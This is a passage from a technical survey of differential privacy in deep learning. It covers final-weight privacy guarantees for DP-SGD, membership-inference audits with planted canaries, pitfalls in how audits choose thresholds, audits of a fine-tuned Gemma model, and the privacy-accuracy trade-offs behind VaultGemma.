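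1. Split the current weight into two parts. The nearest multiple of ten stores the evidence from earlier steps, and the remainder is the newest noisy sum, which may include the extra record.
2. Calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the remainder, as an attacker watching that step would.
3. Change the weight so that the remainder disappears and the new evidence joins the stored total.

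The loss divides the change among an enormous number of examples, so each example's gradient stays within the clipping limit, even though no single example could make a change this large. The noise is too small to affect the stored total. If there is more noise, the same method can use multiples of a hundred or a thousand. The attacker then reads the total from the final weight and gets the result of the best possible test on all the steps.

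Annamalai ran this training 10,000 times, half of them with the extra record, for guarantees from ε = 1 to ε = 10. The attacker's error rates almost exactly matched the trade-off curve for someone who sees every step. The measured values of ε also matched the theoretical ones, although a few were slightly too high and none had confidence intervals.

A theorem that covers every loss therefore cannot give a lower μ for the final weights than for the whole run. Ordinary networks may not store their training history in this way, though. Annamalai leaves open whether the result applies to common choices such as cross-entropy loss with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such losses might have some property that hides early steps, but nobody has yet identified one that would support a proof.

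### Crafted gradients

A second way to study the problem is to attack real networks as strongly as DP-SGD's rules allow. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) did this in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. Their attacker directly chooses the gradients that the disputed record will contribute, rather than looking for a damaging training example, and must choose them all before training starts. The attacker knows the starting weights, the other data and the batches, but sees only the final weights.

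Their simplest attack picks one of the network's weights at random and gives it a gradient of the maximum size C, with zero for all the other weights. After training, the attacker checks how far the chosen weight has moved. On two CIFAR-10 networks, with the crafted gradient present in all 250 steps, the measured ε matched the limit from a numerical accountant, so hiding the intermediate states gave no added protection.

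The attack works because large networks have far more weights than a batch has examples. The ordinary gradients spread their limited length over all those weights, so they barely move the one the attacker chose. In a network with only 68 weights, choosing a weight at random worked less well. The attacker had to simulate the training first and choose the weight that moved least to bring the measured ε almost up to the limit again.

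The attack no longer reached the accountant's limit when Cebere and colleagues inserted the crafted gradient only every 5th or 25th step. They made the runs longer to keep 250 insertions, so the limit stayed the same. The gap was wider at 25 steps than at 5. If the steps in between added only noise, μ would fall by a factor of √5 (about 2.2) with insertions every 5 steps and by a factor of 5 with insertions every 25.

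A stronger attacker might use the later steps to preserve evidence of the crafted gradient. Cebere and colleagues tested this on a model with one weight, inserting the crafted gradient only in the first step. The attacker also designs the loss so that, after the first step, the other examples' gradients are as large as clipping permits and their direction depends on which side of a threshold the weight is on. A small difference at the start can therefore determine the direction of every later step.

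The simulation ran for 25 steps. When the batch was large compared with the noise, the final weight revealed as much as the first step had, so hiding the intermediate states again gave no extra privacy. When the batch was small, the noise sometimes pushed the weight across the threshold and destroyed part of the evidence, so the measured privacy loss fell, but it levelled off above zero. For convex losses, by contrast, the privacy loss from a record used once falls towards zero in proportion to 1/√T.

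These simulations suggest that a better guarantee may be possible for small batches, but they don't prove it, since another loss might preserve more evidence. Many private training runs also use large batches. The CIFAR-10 run from earlier sections has about 16,384 images per batch and a noise multiplier of only 9.4, so with a worst-case loss, the other examples in a batch could easily outweigh the noise.

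Real records may not be able to produce such gradients. But Cebere and colleagues cite work on "privacy backdoors" by Feng and Tramèr, who chose a network's design and starting weights so that one input produced a gradient almost entirely in a single direction throughout training. A developer who starts from someone else's pretrained weights therefore can't rule out the simpler attack. Making one record also control the other examples' gradients seems much harder.

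### Estimating the leak with a linear loss

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, suggest an estimate for ordinary networks: calculate the privacy of the final weights as if the loss were linear. Every example's gradient then stays the same throughout training, and the final weights are just a sum of gradients and noise. Under the add/remove relation, the attacker has to tell apart

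N(0, σ²T) and Binomial(T, p) + N(0, σ²T).

The binomial term counts how many of the T batches included the record, where each batch includes it with probability p. The resulting guarantee is proven for a linear loss, where no smaller one is valid, but it is only a heuristic for a neural network. Steinke and colleagues chose this heuristic because known attacks work best when the planted record's gradient stays constant and doesn't affect the other gradients.

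The estimate is easy to approximate when p is small compared with σ². In the MNIST run with σ = 0.5 and 100 passes, each record enters about 100 of the 23,400 batches. The total noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √23,400, or about 77, so μ is about 100/77 = 1.3, compared with 4.78 from the approximate formula for the whole run. With so little noise, an attacker who sees every step can sometimes recognise the steps that used the record, but cannot do so once all the steps have been added together.

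With more noise, this advantage nearly disappears. In the CIFAR-10 run with σ = 9.4, a record enters 655 batches on average, and the total noise has a standard deviation of 420. The heuristic therefore gives μ = 1.56, almost the same as the standard value of 1.57, so even if it were proven, publishing only the final weights would barely strengthen the guarantee.

Steinke and colleagues compared their estimate with attacks on final weights. They trained 1,024 CIFAR-10 classifiers for each experiment, half of them with a canary, a record planted so that an attack can test for it. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, on conversations. The canaries for Gemma 2 were tokens, or pieces of text, that didn't otherwise appear in the data.

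| Model and batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | ε measured by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The standard ε rises steeply as batches get smaller, but the heuristic and the measured values hardly change. Model quality also hardly changes, and the classifiers' accuracy stays between 78% and 80%. Steinke and colleagues conclude that the usual advice to train privately with very large batches may come more from the standard analysis than from any real difference in privacy. But the measured values are only lower bounds, and a better attack could raise them.

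The heuristic can also be wrong, as they show with several artificial examples. Most of these use a penalty that depends only on the weights, so DP-SGD doesn't clip its gradient:

- **A penalty that erases the previous weights at every step.** The final weights then contain only the last step. The heuristic ε can fall as training gets longer, so the true ε for that one step can be higher than the estimate for the whole run.
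- **A weaker penalty that halves the previous weights.** With three steps, p = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the heuristic gives ε = 2.222 and a single step gives 2.182, but the true value is at least 2.274. Across the settings they tried, the excess over the larger of the two estimates was at most about 3%.
- **A penalty that keeps a history.** At each step it moves every number to the next weight in a row and multiplies it by a large constant. Later noise is then tiny by comparison, and the final weights contain a separate noisy record of every step.
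- **Malicious training data.** Without any penalty, a specially designed model and dataset can store the steps in the final weights. The attack's measured ε reached the standard limit.

The last two failures are as large as possible, though neither is likely to happen by accident. Steinke and colleagues themselves say that heuristics "cannot replace rigorous theoretical analyses".

### Proven limits for non-convex losses

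Several papers have proved limits on privacy loss that stop growing with the number of steps, even when the training loss is non-convex. They avoid the counterexamples by adding conditions, usually that the weights stay inside a bounded set. In *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) gave the first such result, using either a bounded set or a penalty on large weights.

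Keeping the weights in a bounded set helps because the noise added in the last step then always limits how much the final weights can reveal. If any two possible weight vectors are at most D apart before that noise is added, and the noise has standard deviation v, then μ is at most D/v. This limit is useless unless the set is very small. For example, with D = 1 and v = 0.001, it only guarantees that μ is at most 1,000.

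*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) improved on the earlier result by spreading the difference between the two runs over the noise of many steps, much as shifted interpolation does. A non-convex step can stretch that difference, so the noise from later steps hides less of it. The paper's limit on privacy loss levels off later, and at a higher value, than in the convex case.

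Kong and Ribero (2024), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, analysed clipped gradients and batches in a fixed order, which is closer to common practice. Their limit on privacy loss keeps growing with the number of passes unless the weights are bounded. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, derived explicit formulas for smooth losses. Their Rényi limit also levels off if the weights are confined to a bounded set, and otherwise grows in proportion to the number of steps. The main term of the bounded limit is proportional to (D/v)², so a large set again gives a useless guarantee.

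Most of these results also require a bound on how quickly the gradients can change, which a network with ReLU units lacks because it isn't smooth. Chien and Li weakened the requirement to Hölder continuity, which allows the gradient to change by up to a constant times a power of the distance between two sets of weights. They estimated the constant for a small two-layer network, but didn't claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general. An estimate from experiments can't support a guarantee that has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

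Research has since extended to zeroth-order training, which saves memory by not computing gradients. Each step shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, compares the model's error at the two points, and adjusts the weights along that direction. Developers have used private versions to fine-tune language models with more than 60 billion weights. These versions add noise only along the random direction, but the usual proofs for final weights require noise in every direction.

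*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) solves this by adding a little noise in all directions as well. It proves the first limit on privacy loss for zeroth-order training that stops growing with the number of steps. It also shows that using several perpendicular directions per step can improve privacy with the same total noise, a benefit that doesn't appear in a composition analysis. The theorem covers non-convex losses, although the limit must then be computed numerically. But the losses must still be smooth, their gradients must have limited length, and the weights must stay inside a ball, so the result doesn't give ordinary fine-tuning a lower μ.

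Another approach adds noise to the training objective instead of to each step. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) analyses this method's final weights without composition, but its proof requires strong convexity and a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression.

### What a developer can claim

For a deep network trained with ordinary DP-SGD, a developer can't claim any proven reduction in μ for publishing only the final weights. They should still report the figure from a numerical accountant, which assumes that the attacker saw every step. They can also report the linear-loss estimate if they label it as an estimate, but should not use it to justify adding less noise while claiming the original guarantee.

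A developer who trains only the last layer of a network can sometimes claim a stronger guarantee. If the earlier layers are fixed and were trained on public data, training the last layer is logistic regression on their outputs. With a penalty on large weights, the loss is strongly convex, and the theorem of Bok and colleagues can apply. The developer has to limit the size of the inputs to the last layer so that the gradients are bounded without clipping, because clipping could break the contraction that the proof relies on. They also have to choose a small enough learning rate and use one of the batch schemes the theorems cover.

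Any such reduction holds only while the intermediate states stay secret. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* notes that a developer can often keep them secret by computing all the gradients themselves and never publishing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved partway through training. This isn't possible in ordinary federated learning, because the server sends intermediate weights to participants' phones. If someone sees those weights, or a checkpoint leaks years later, the standard μ still applies, but a smaller μ calculated for the final weights alone does not.

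## How much do attacks on trained models recover?

The proven μ of a training run is an upper limit on what any attacker can learn. An audit gives a lower limit on μ. A researcher attacks the training procedure, counts how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest μ consistent with the result. If the two limits are close, nobody can improve the proof by much, but if they are far apart, either the proven μ is higher than necessary or the attack is weak.

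### How an audit works

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, describe the standard procedure, which takes many training runs:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary that the model is likely to memorise, such as a blank or mislabelled image.
2. Train many models with the canary in the data and many without it, using fresh noise each time.
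3. Give each model a score that tends to be higher if it was trained on the canary. A simple score is minus the model's error on the canary.
4. Choose a threshold, and declare "in" for every model that scores above it.
5. Count how often this is right for the models trained with the canary and wrong for the others. These are the true and false positive rates.
6. Rearrange the limit TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ) to get

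μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

The rates in step 5 come from a limited number of runs, so the attack may have succeeded partly by chance. To allow for this, the auditor replaces the false positive rate with an upper confidence limit and the true positive rate with a lower one. Auditors usually calculate these limits with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution directly. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the resulting bound on μ holds with at least 95% confidence.

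For example, an attack with a false positive rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 39% gives an estimate of μ = 1.0. The bound depends on how many models the auditor trained.

| Models trained with the canary, and again without it | Lower bound on μ at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 |

The number of runs also limits how large a μ an audit can detect. With 1,000 models of each kind, even an attack that never makes a mistake proves only that μ is at least 5.4.

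A lower bound of 0.81 contradicts a claim of μ = 0.5, so there must be a fault in the code or the analysis, unless this is one of the 5% of cases where the bound is too high. The same bound can't establish a claim of μ = 1, because the guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible test, and the audit used only one pair and one test. Another canary or a better score might have given a bound of 3.

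### Inferring rare events from common ones

Early audits tried to measure ε directly, which takes an enormous number of runs because, at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε depends on outputs so rare that an auditor may never see one. In the example with 1,000 models of each kind, applying the (ε, δ) inequalities to the two rates proves only that ε is at least 1.1. If the trade-off function is Gaussian, the same rates give μ ≥ 0.81, which converts to ε ≥ 3.4.

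Nasr, Hayes and colleagues introduced this shortcut in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023). They compare it to estimating the mean and variance of a bell curve from a few samples, then calculating its tails without observing them. They also let the attacker see every update to the model, so each training step gave a separate observation, and used the composition rules to get an estimate for the whole run. This cut the number of training runs from thousands to two. Their estimates nearly matched the proven guarantee on ordinary datasets, whereas earlier audits had come this close only on artificial ones, such as a dataset that was empty apart from the canary.

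The bound on μ is valid for a trade-off function of any shape, because μ-GDP limits the true positive rate at every false positive rate, but converting the bound to ε is valid only if the shape is Gaussian. For example, the smallest valid μ for randomised response with ε = 1 is 1.23, which an audit with enough runs would nearly reach. Converting 1.23 to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives 5.6, although the true ε is at most 1.

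*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* proves that the curve need not be Gaussian when batches are random or when only the final output is public, and both conditions apply to most released models. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting the bound on μ without converting it.

Someone who downloads a model can't see the updates made during training. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) therefore gave their attacker only the finished model's outputs, but let the auditor craft the starting weights to make the canary stand out. With samples of 1,000 records from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured ε of 7.21 and 6.95, compared with a proven limit of 10. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this corresponds to a μ of about 1.5, compared with a limit of 2.0. As described in the previous section, attacks with crafted gradients have reached the proven limit from the final weights alone.

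Without such help, attacks find much less. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated a 2020 audit by Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, which attacked a small network trained on pictures of clothing and used a specially designed, unusual image as the canary. The proven ε was 8, but the best valid lower bound was 1.10. The proof is therefore nearly tight for the worst case, but the leakage from an ordinary record in an ordinary run is unknown and could be anywhere between 1.10 and 8.

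### Audits with a single training run

Nobody can afford to train a large language model a thousand times for an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed how to do it with one run, by planting many canaries at once:

1. Prepare a large set of canaries, and toss a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the data.
2. Train the model once and score every canary.
3. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
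4. Count the correct guesses and find the smallest ε that could plausibly explain so many.

The canaries all affect the same model, so their scores are not independent. The method still works because differential privacy limits how accurate each guess can be, even when the attacker knows the coin tosses for the other canaries. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, for example, each guess is right with probability at most 73%.

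Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025) kept the same experiment but compared the guesses with a whole trade-off function, usually the Gaussian one, instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. This gave higher bounds from the same scores.

Turning a score into a guess still throws information away, because a score far above the threshold counts the same as one just above it. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves. At every step, they measure how far the noisy gradient points in the canary's direction. They add up these measurements over all T steps and divide by √T. If the clipping limit is 1 and each canary in the data enters a batch with probability p, the score approximately follows

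N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(p√T, σ² + p(1 − p)) with it.

In Agrawal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, T was 2,500, p was about 0.082 and σ was about 2.62, so the two bell curves were about 1.56 standard deviations apart and had almost the same width. The auditor therefore faces the test that defines GDP, with a μ of about 1.56. Agrawal and colleagues estimated both curves from 5,000 canaries, then reported the lowest ε given by any pair of curves consistent with the scores.

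They compared the three methods on a correct program and on three faulty ones. The developer claims ε = 8 in every case.

| Program | True ε | Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski | Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the analysis assumed | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
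| Twice the sampling rate the analysis assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The claimed ε is 8, so a lower bound above 8 exposes a fault. The new method detected all three faults, the method of Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri detected two, and the original method detected none. On the correct program, the lower bound of 6.65 rules out any μ below about 1.43. The claimed ε corresponds to a μ of about 1.67 for a Gaussian mechanism.

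The extra power comes from assuming that the scores follow bell curves, and the stated 95% confidence depends on that assumption. The assumption holds if the canary's gradient always has the maximum length and the other records' gradients contribute nothing in its direction. Agrawal and colleagues ensured the first condition by planting gradients directly instead of real images. They tested the second by comparing the scores with simulations that had no other records, and found no visible difference outside the extreme tails, where they had few scores. They calculated that under these conditions, the distribution of the scores differs from a bell curve by about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the region that determines ε. This calculation wouldn't apply to a real record, because its gradient usually shrinks as the model learns the record.

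The auditor also sees every noisy gradient. This method therefore works well for developers checking their own code, but its result doesn't show what somebody could learn from the released weights.

### Picking the best threshold

Many auditors try every threshold and report the highest bound. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that this invalidates the stated confidence if the auditor uses the same scores to choose the threshold and calculate the bound. Each threshold has a small chance of giving too high a bound by luck, and picking the highest makes such an error more likely.

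They measured the effect by simulating a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ and auditing it 10,000 times in each setting. If the bound exceeds the true μ, an auditor could wrongly accuse an honest developer. At 95% confidence, this should happen in at most 5% of audits. With μ = 2, it happened in 1.8% of audits with 100 scores of each kind, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

There are several valid ways to choose a threshold:

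- **Fix it in advance**, at the risk of choosing a poor one.
- **Hold out some scores**, choose the threshold on those and calculate the bound from the rest.
- **Use wider error margins** that hold for all thresholds at once.
- **Split the scores into five parts** and let each part in turn choose a threshold for the other four. The auditor can then report the best of the five bounds, provided each one uses a stricter confidence level.

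Dorseuil and colleagues suggest the last method as a default. They reran several well-known audits and compared the usual bound on ε with the best valid one.

| Audit | Proven ε | Bound with the best threshold | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, all updates visible | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
| Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, one run | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| | 8 | 3.57 | 3.1 |
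| Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, one run | 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| | 8 | 5.18 | 4.39 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

The correction matters most when the proven ε is small, where it removes almost everything some audits seemed to find. At larger values, the audits come fairly close to the proof. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are too cautious. They overshot the true value in fewer than 0.5% of the simulated audits, when 5% would have been acceptable. The original bounds are still reasonable estimates of the leak, but nobody should use them to accuse a developer of breaking a guarantee. Nasr and colleagues, among others, had acknowledged the problem in their paper.

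### Planted emails in a language model

Developers are more likely to fine-tune a language model on private text than to train the small image classifiers that are convenient to audit. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with about 12 billion weights, on roughly 466,000 Enron emails. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the main experiments, they trained for one pass through the data without clipping or noise.

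Mitchell and colleagues' new canaries were fake office emails that Gemma wrote at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often. At 0.8 the emails look normal, at 2 they start sensibly and drift into nonsense, and at 3 they are nonsense almost from the start. The researchers compared these with several older kinds of canary, including real Enron emails held out of training, real openings that Gemma continued, and random tokens.

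For each kind, they made 6,000 canaries, planted half of them and kept the other half for comparison. They varied the number of copies of each planted canary from 1 to 30. They scored each canary by how much fine-tuning increased the logarithm of its probability. They estimated μ as the largest value of Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) over a range of thresholds. A small adjustment to the rates limits the estimate to at most 7.17, and an estimate of 7.17 means the attack separated all 6,000 canaries perfectly.

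When the attacker had the weights and each canary appeared ten times in the training data, the attack reached this ceiling for the highest-temperature emails. Random tokens were harder to detect unless they appeared 30 times, apparently because LoRA has too little capacity to memorise them. When Mitchell and colleagues trained all the weights of the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the attack also reached the ceiling for random tokens with ten copies. The best canary therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, and a low audit result may only mean that the auditor chose an unsuitable canary.

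Some developers keep the fine-tuned weights secret and release text the model has written. To test this setup, Mitchell and colleagues had each fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails. Their attacker saw only those emails, fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on them and looked for the original canaries in the copy.

| Canary | Estimated μ from the text, 3 copies | 10 copies | True positive rate at 1% false positives, 10 copies |
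|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's emails, temperature 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.87 | 17% |
| Gemma's emails, temperature 1 | 0.48 | 2.23 | 18% |
| Gemma's emails, temperature 2 | 0.36 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Gemma's emails, temperature 3 | 0.26 | 2.52 | 24% |
| Real opening, continued by Gemma | 0.39 | 2.04 | 17% |
| Held-out Enron emails | not tested | 1.45 | 12% |
| Random tokens | not tested | 0.61 | 2.4% |

Releasing only text made the attack much harder. At an estimated μ of 2.5, an attacker can get both error rates down to about 11%, while at 7.17 they can get both down to about one in 6,000. But keeping the weights secret clearly doesn't make the text safe. An older test, which looks for the canaries' word pairs in the released text, missed this leak, estimating μ at no more than 0.27 for the same data. Figures that small may be mostly noise, since choosing the best of many thresholds gives a positive estimate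 even when nothing has leaked.

These values all come from particular attacks and are not guarantees. Training added no noise, so there is no proven limit on what a stronger attack or a more memorable record could reveal. The values also describe a group of copies, so by the group rule from an earlier section, an estimate of 2.5 for ten copies shows only that μ for one record is at least about 0.25.

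Mitchell and colleagues also tried DP-SGD on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, with one copy of each canary and a noise multiplier of only 1/256. They trained until the model was about as good as one trained without privacy. The proven μ for this run is about 13,000, which offers no protection. Even if each record took part in only five steps, μ would be 572.

The attacks found far less than these figures allow. Only Gemma's own emails gave an estimate above 1.35, the level at which an attacker can catch 75% of members with 25% false positives. Every older kind of canary stayed below that level, so an auditor using only those might have passed this run as safe. In a shorter run, adding the same noise to clipping pushed the estimates below 1.35 for all but a few kinds of canary. A tiny amount of noise can therefore defeat many current attacks without providing a meaningful guarantee.

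### A filter that lowers the audit result

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, published in August 2026, treats the gap between proven and measured privacy as something a developer can deliberately widen. Its version of DP-SGD drops the most conspicuous records during training. After each pass through the data, it ranks the records in each class by a score, usually the largest entry in the record's clipped gradient, and removes the top few for the rest of the run. In the image experiments, it removed five records per class after each pass, or 8% to 10% of the data in total.

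The filter doesn't weaken the proven guarantee, because each record's score depends only on that record and the current noisy model. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one also contains a canary, and the program drops the top five records from each. If the canary is in the top five, the program drops it and four ordinary records from one dataset, and the same four plus one more from the other. If it isn't, the program drops the same five records from both. Either way, the remaining datasets still differ in one record, so the usual composition argument still applies.

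The table shows the ε that audits measured when the proven value was 10. Each audit used 400 models, half of them with canaries.

| Canary | Dataset | Ordinary DP-SGD | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| Image built from the data's least common direction | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| The same | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Group of 500 mislabelled images | CIFAR-10 | 3.54 | 2.67 |

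The filter lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point or less in these experiments. On a dataset of shopping records, it lowered accuracy by 4.6 points at the same proven ε and didn't reduce the measured value to zero.

These audits converted μ to ε and picked the best threshold from the same scores they evaluated, both of which can inflate the results. On MNIST, the filter still looks effective when the threshold is chosen using separate models. In an audit with 1,000 models and a blank canary, holding out half the models for this purpose lowered the measured ε from 4.01 to 2.31 for ordinary DP-SGD and from 0.09 to zero for the filtered version. With a blank canary on the simpler of the two CIFAR-10 networks, however, the held-out audits measured zero for ordinary DP-SGD too, so they provide no evidence that the filter helped there.

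The paper offers two explanations for the near-zero results. Either filtered training leaks less than the proof allows, or current audits can't detect what it leaks.

There is good reason to believe the first explanation for the canaries themselves. Even when the researchers designed a canary to evade the filter, the program dropped it after an average of 6 to 17 of the 100 passes. By the sum-of-squares rule, a record used in 6% to 17% of the steps has about 24% to 41% of the μ of a record used throughout. A proven μ of 2 would fall to roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for that record, which an audit with 400 models could easily miss.

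This reasoning doesn't apply to the records that stay. A record just below the cut-off takes part in the whole run, and the original μ is still the only limit on what the model reveals about it. The experiment also covered the other MNIST images after filtering, but those images were in the data in every run, so it could show only whether the model's errors on them revealed the canary's presence, not whether an attacker could detect the images.

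The filter can also expose records that ordinary training would hide. In one attack, the researchers planted 500 crafted gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so the two groups cancelled out. The filter dropped the larger gradients, and nothing then cancelled the smaller ones. The measured ε for the whole group rose from 4.43 without the filter to 27.26 with it. This attack requires direct control of the gradients and knowledge of the filter's settings, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with real inputs.

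The second explanation is therefore the safer assumption for anyone choosing a privacy level. A developer can use the filter as an extra precaution because it doesn't change the proven μ, but an audit result of zero doesn't justify adding less noise.

The filter also disadvantages the people whose records it drops, because the model no longer learns from them. In a test with coloured digits, where 5% of each class had an unusual colour, the filter removed 21% to 28% of the unusually coloured digits and less than 1% of the others. When only 0.5% had the unusual colour, it removed all the unusually coloured digits.

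## How small can the privacy parameter be in a useful model?

A developer lowers μ by adding noise, training for fewer steps or using each record less often, and all three usually make the model less accurate. The drop in accuracy depends mainly on the size of the private dataset and on how much the model has already learned from other data.

### Image classifiers

De and colleagues published influential results on private image classification in 2022. Gomez and colleagues later restated them in terms of μ, but their summary table understates μ, so the values below come from the CIFAR-10 training settings.

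| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | Accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 0.46 | 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 0.86 | 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 1.57 | 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |

Lowering μ from 1.57 to 0.25 cuts the share of members that an attacker can identify at a 1% false positive rate from 22% to 1.9%. It also reduces accuracy by about 25 percentage points for the network trained from scratch, but by only two for the pretrained network. Pretraining is unusually helpful here because ImageNet's categories overlap with CIFAR-10's. The privacy guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 images.

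Privacy reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the pretrained network's accuracy fell from 81.8% at ε = 8 to 70.3% at ε = 1. On ImageNet itself, a network trained from scratch reached only 32.4% at ε = 8 (μ of about 1.5), while a network pretrained on four billion web images reached 84.4% at ε = 1 (μ of about 0.24).

### More data allows a smaller μ

The noise multiplier σ determines privacy, but accuracy depends more on how much noise is left after averaging over the batch. McKenna, Huang and colleagues call this the noise-batch ratio in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). With a clipping limit of 1, the ratio equals σ/B, where B is the expected batch size.

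The approximate formula for DP-SGD shows what controls this ratio. With N records, the sampling probability is B/N. When σ is well above 1, √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) is close to 1/σ, so

μ ≈ B√T/(Nσ), and therefore σ/B ≈ √T/(N·μ).

The right-hand side does not contain the batch size, so for a fixed number of steps, the noise in the average gradient depends only on N times μ. A dataset ten times as large therefore allows a μ one tenth as large with the same noise. The CIFAR-10 run with μ = 1.57 used 50,000 images and had a noise-batch ratio of about 0.00057. Reaching μ = 0.25 with the same noise and number of steps would take about 314,000 images. De and colleagues had only the 50,000 images, so their run at μ = 0.25 used four times as much noise and fewer than half as many steps.

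With smaller batches, σ is lower and the exponential in the formula matters. The next table applies the formula to 100 million records and 10,000 steps, and shows the noise in the average gradient in millionths of the clipping limit.

| Expected batch size | Noise at μ = 0.5 | Noise at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At μ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in batch size cuts the noise by more than half. The second requires ten times as much computation but cuts the noise by only about 5%. Doubling μ halves the noise with the largest batches but lowers it by only 16% with the smallest. The formula underestimates μ when σ is small, so small batches are worse than the table suggests.

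McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern by experiment. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, all of them BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words. They used 18 levels of noise and a batch size of 1,024, then calculated which combinations of ε, dataset size and larger batch size would produce each noise level. This let them predict the training loss for many settings without running each one.

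They found that extra computation sometimes barely improves a private model unless the developer also adds data or accepts a larger ε. The best model for a given amount of computation usually has at least ten times fewer weights than it would without privacy, because very large batches use computation that could otherwise go toward a larger model. Their baseline settings needed 5 to 100 times as much computation as settings chosen this way to reach similar privacy and accuracy.

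### VaultGemma

Google used these scaling laws to design VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, released in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model*, describe it as the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. They first refined the scaling laws, for example by estimating the best learning rate for each setting from a curve fitted to seven runs with different rates. The final training loss was within 1% of their prediction.

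Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier Gemma 2 27B. Training took 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. That makes about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the data.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence. For a Gaussian mechanism, this corresponds to μ = 0.33, which would limit an attacker to identifying 2.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. But training used a noise multiplier of 0.614, well below the level at which Gomez and colleagues found that μ describes DP-SGD accurately. If the data make up about 12.7 billion sequences, the approximate formula gives a μ of only about 0.05. The values differ because ε at such a tiny δ depends on extremely rare outputs. A μ of 0.05 would therefore not be a valid guarantee, but 0.33 probably overstates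 what most attackers could learn.

One sequence is also a small unit of privacy. The program split long documents into several sequences and could sample the same document up to seven times. Seven copies of a sequence would have a group μ of about 2.3, high enough for an attacker to identify nearly half of such groups at a 1% false positive rate. Sinha and McKenna write in *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's announcement of the model, that it has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. They recommend protecting whole users where developers can match data to people.

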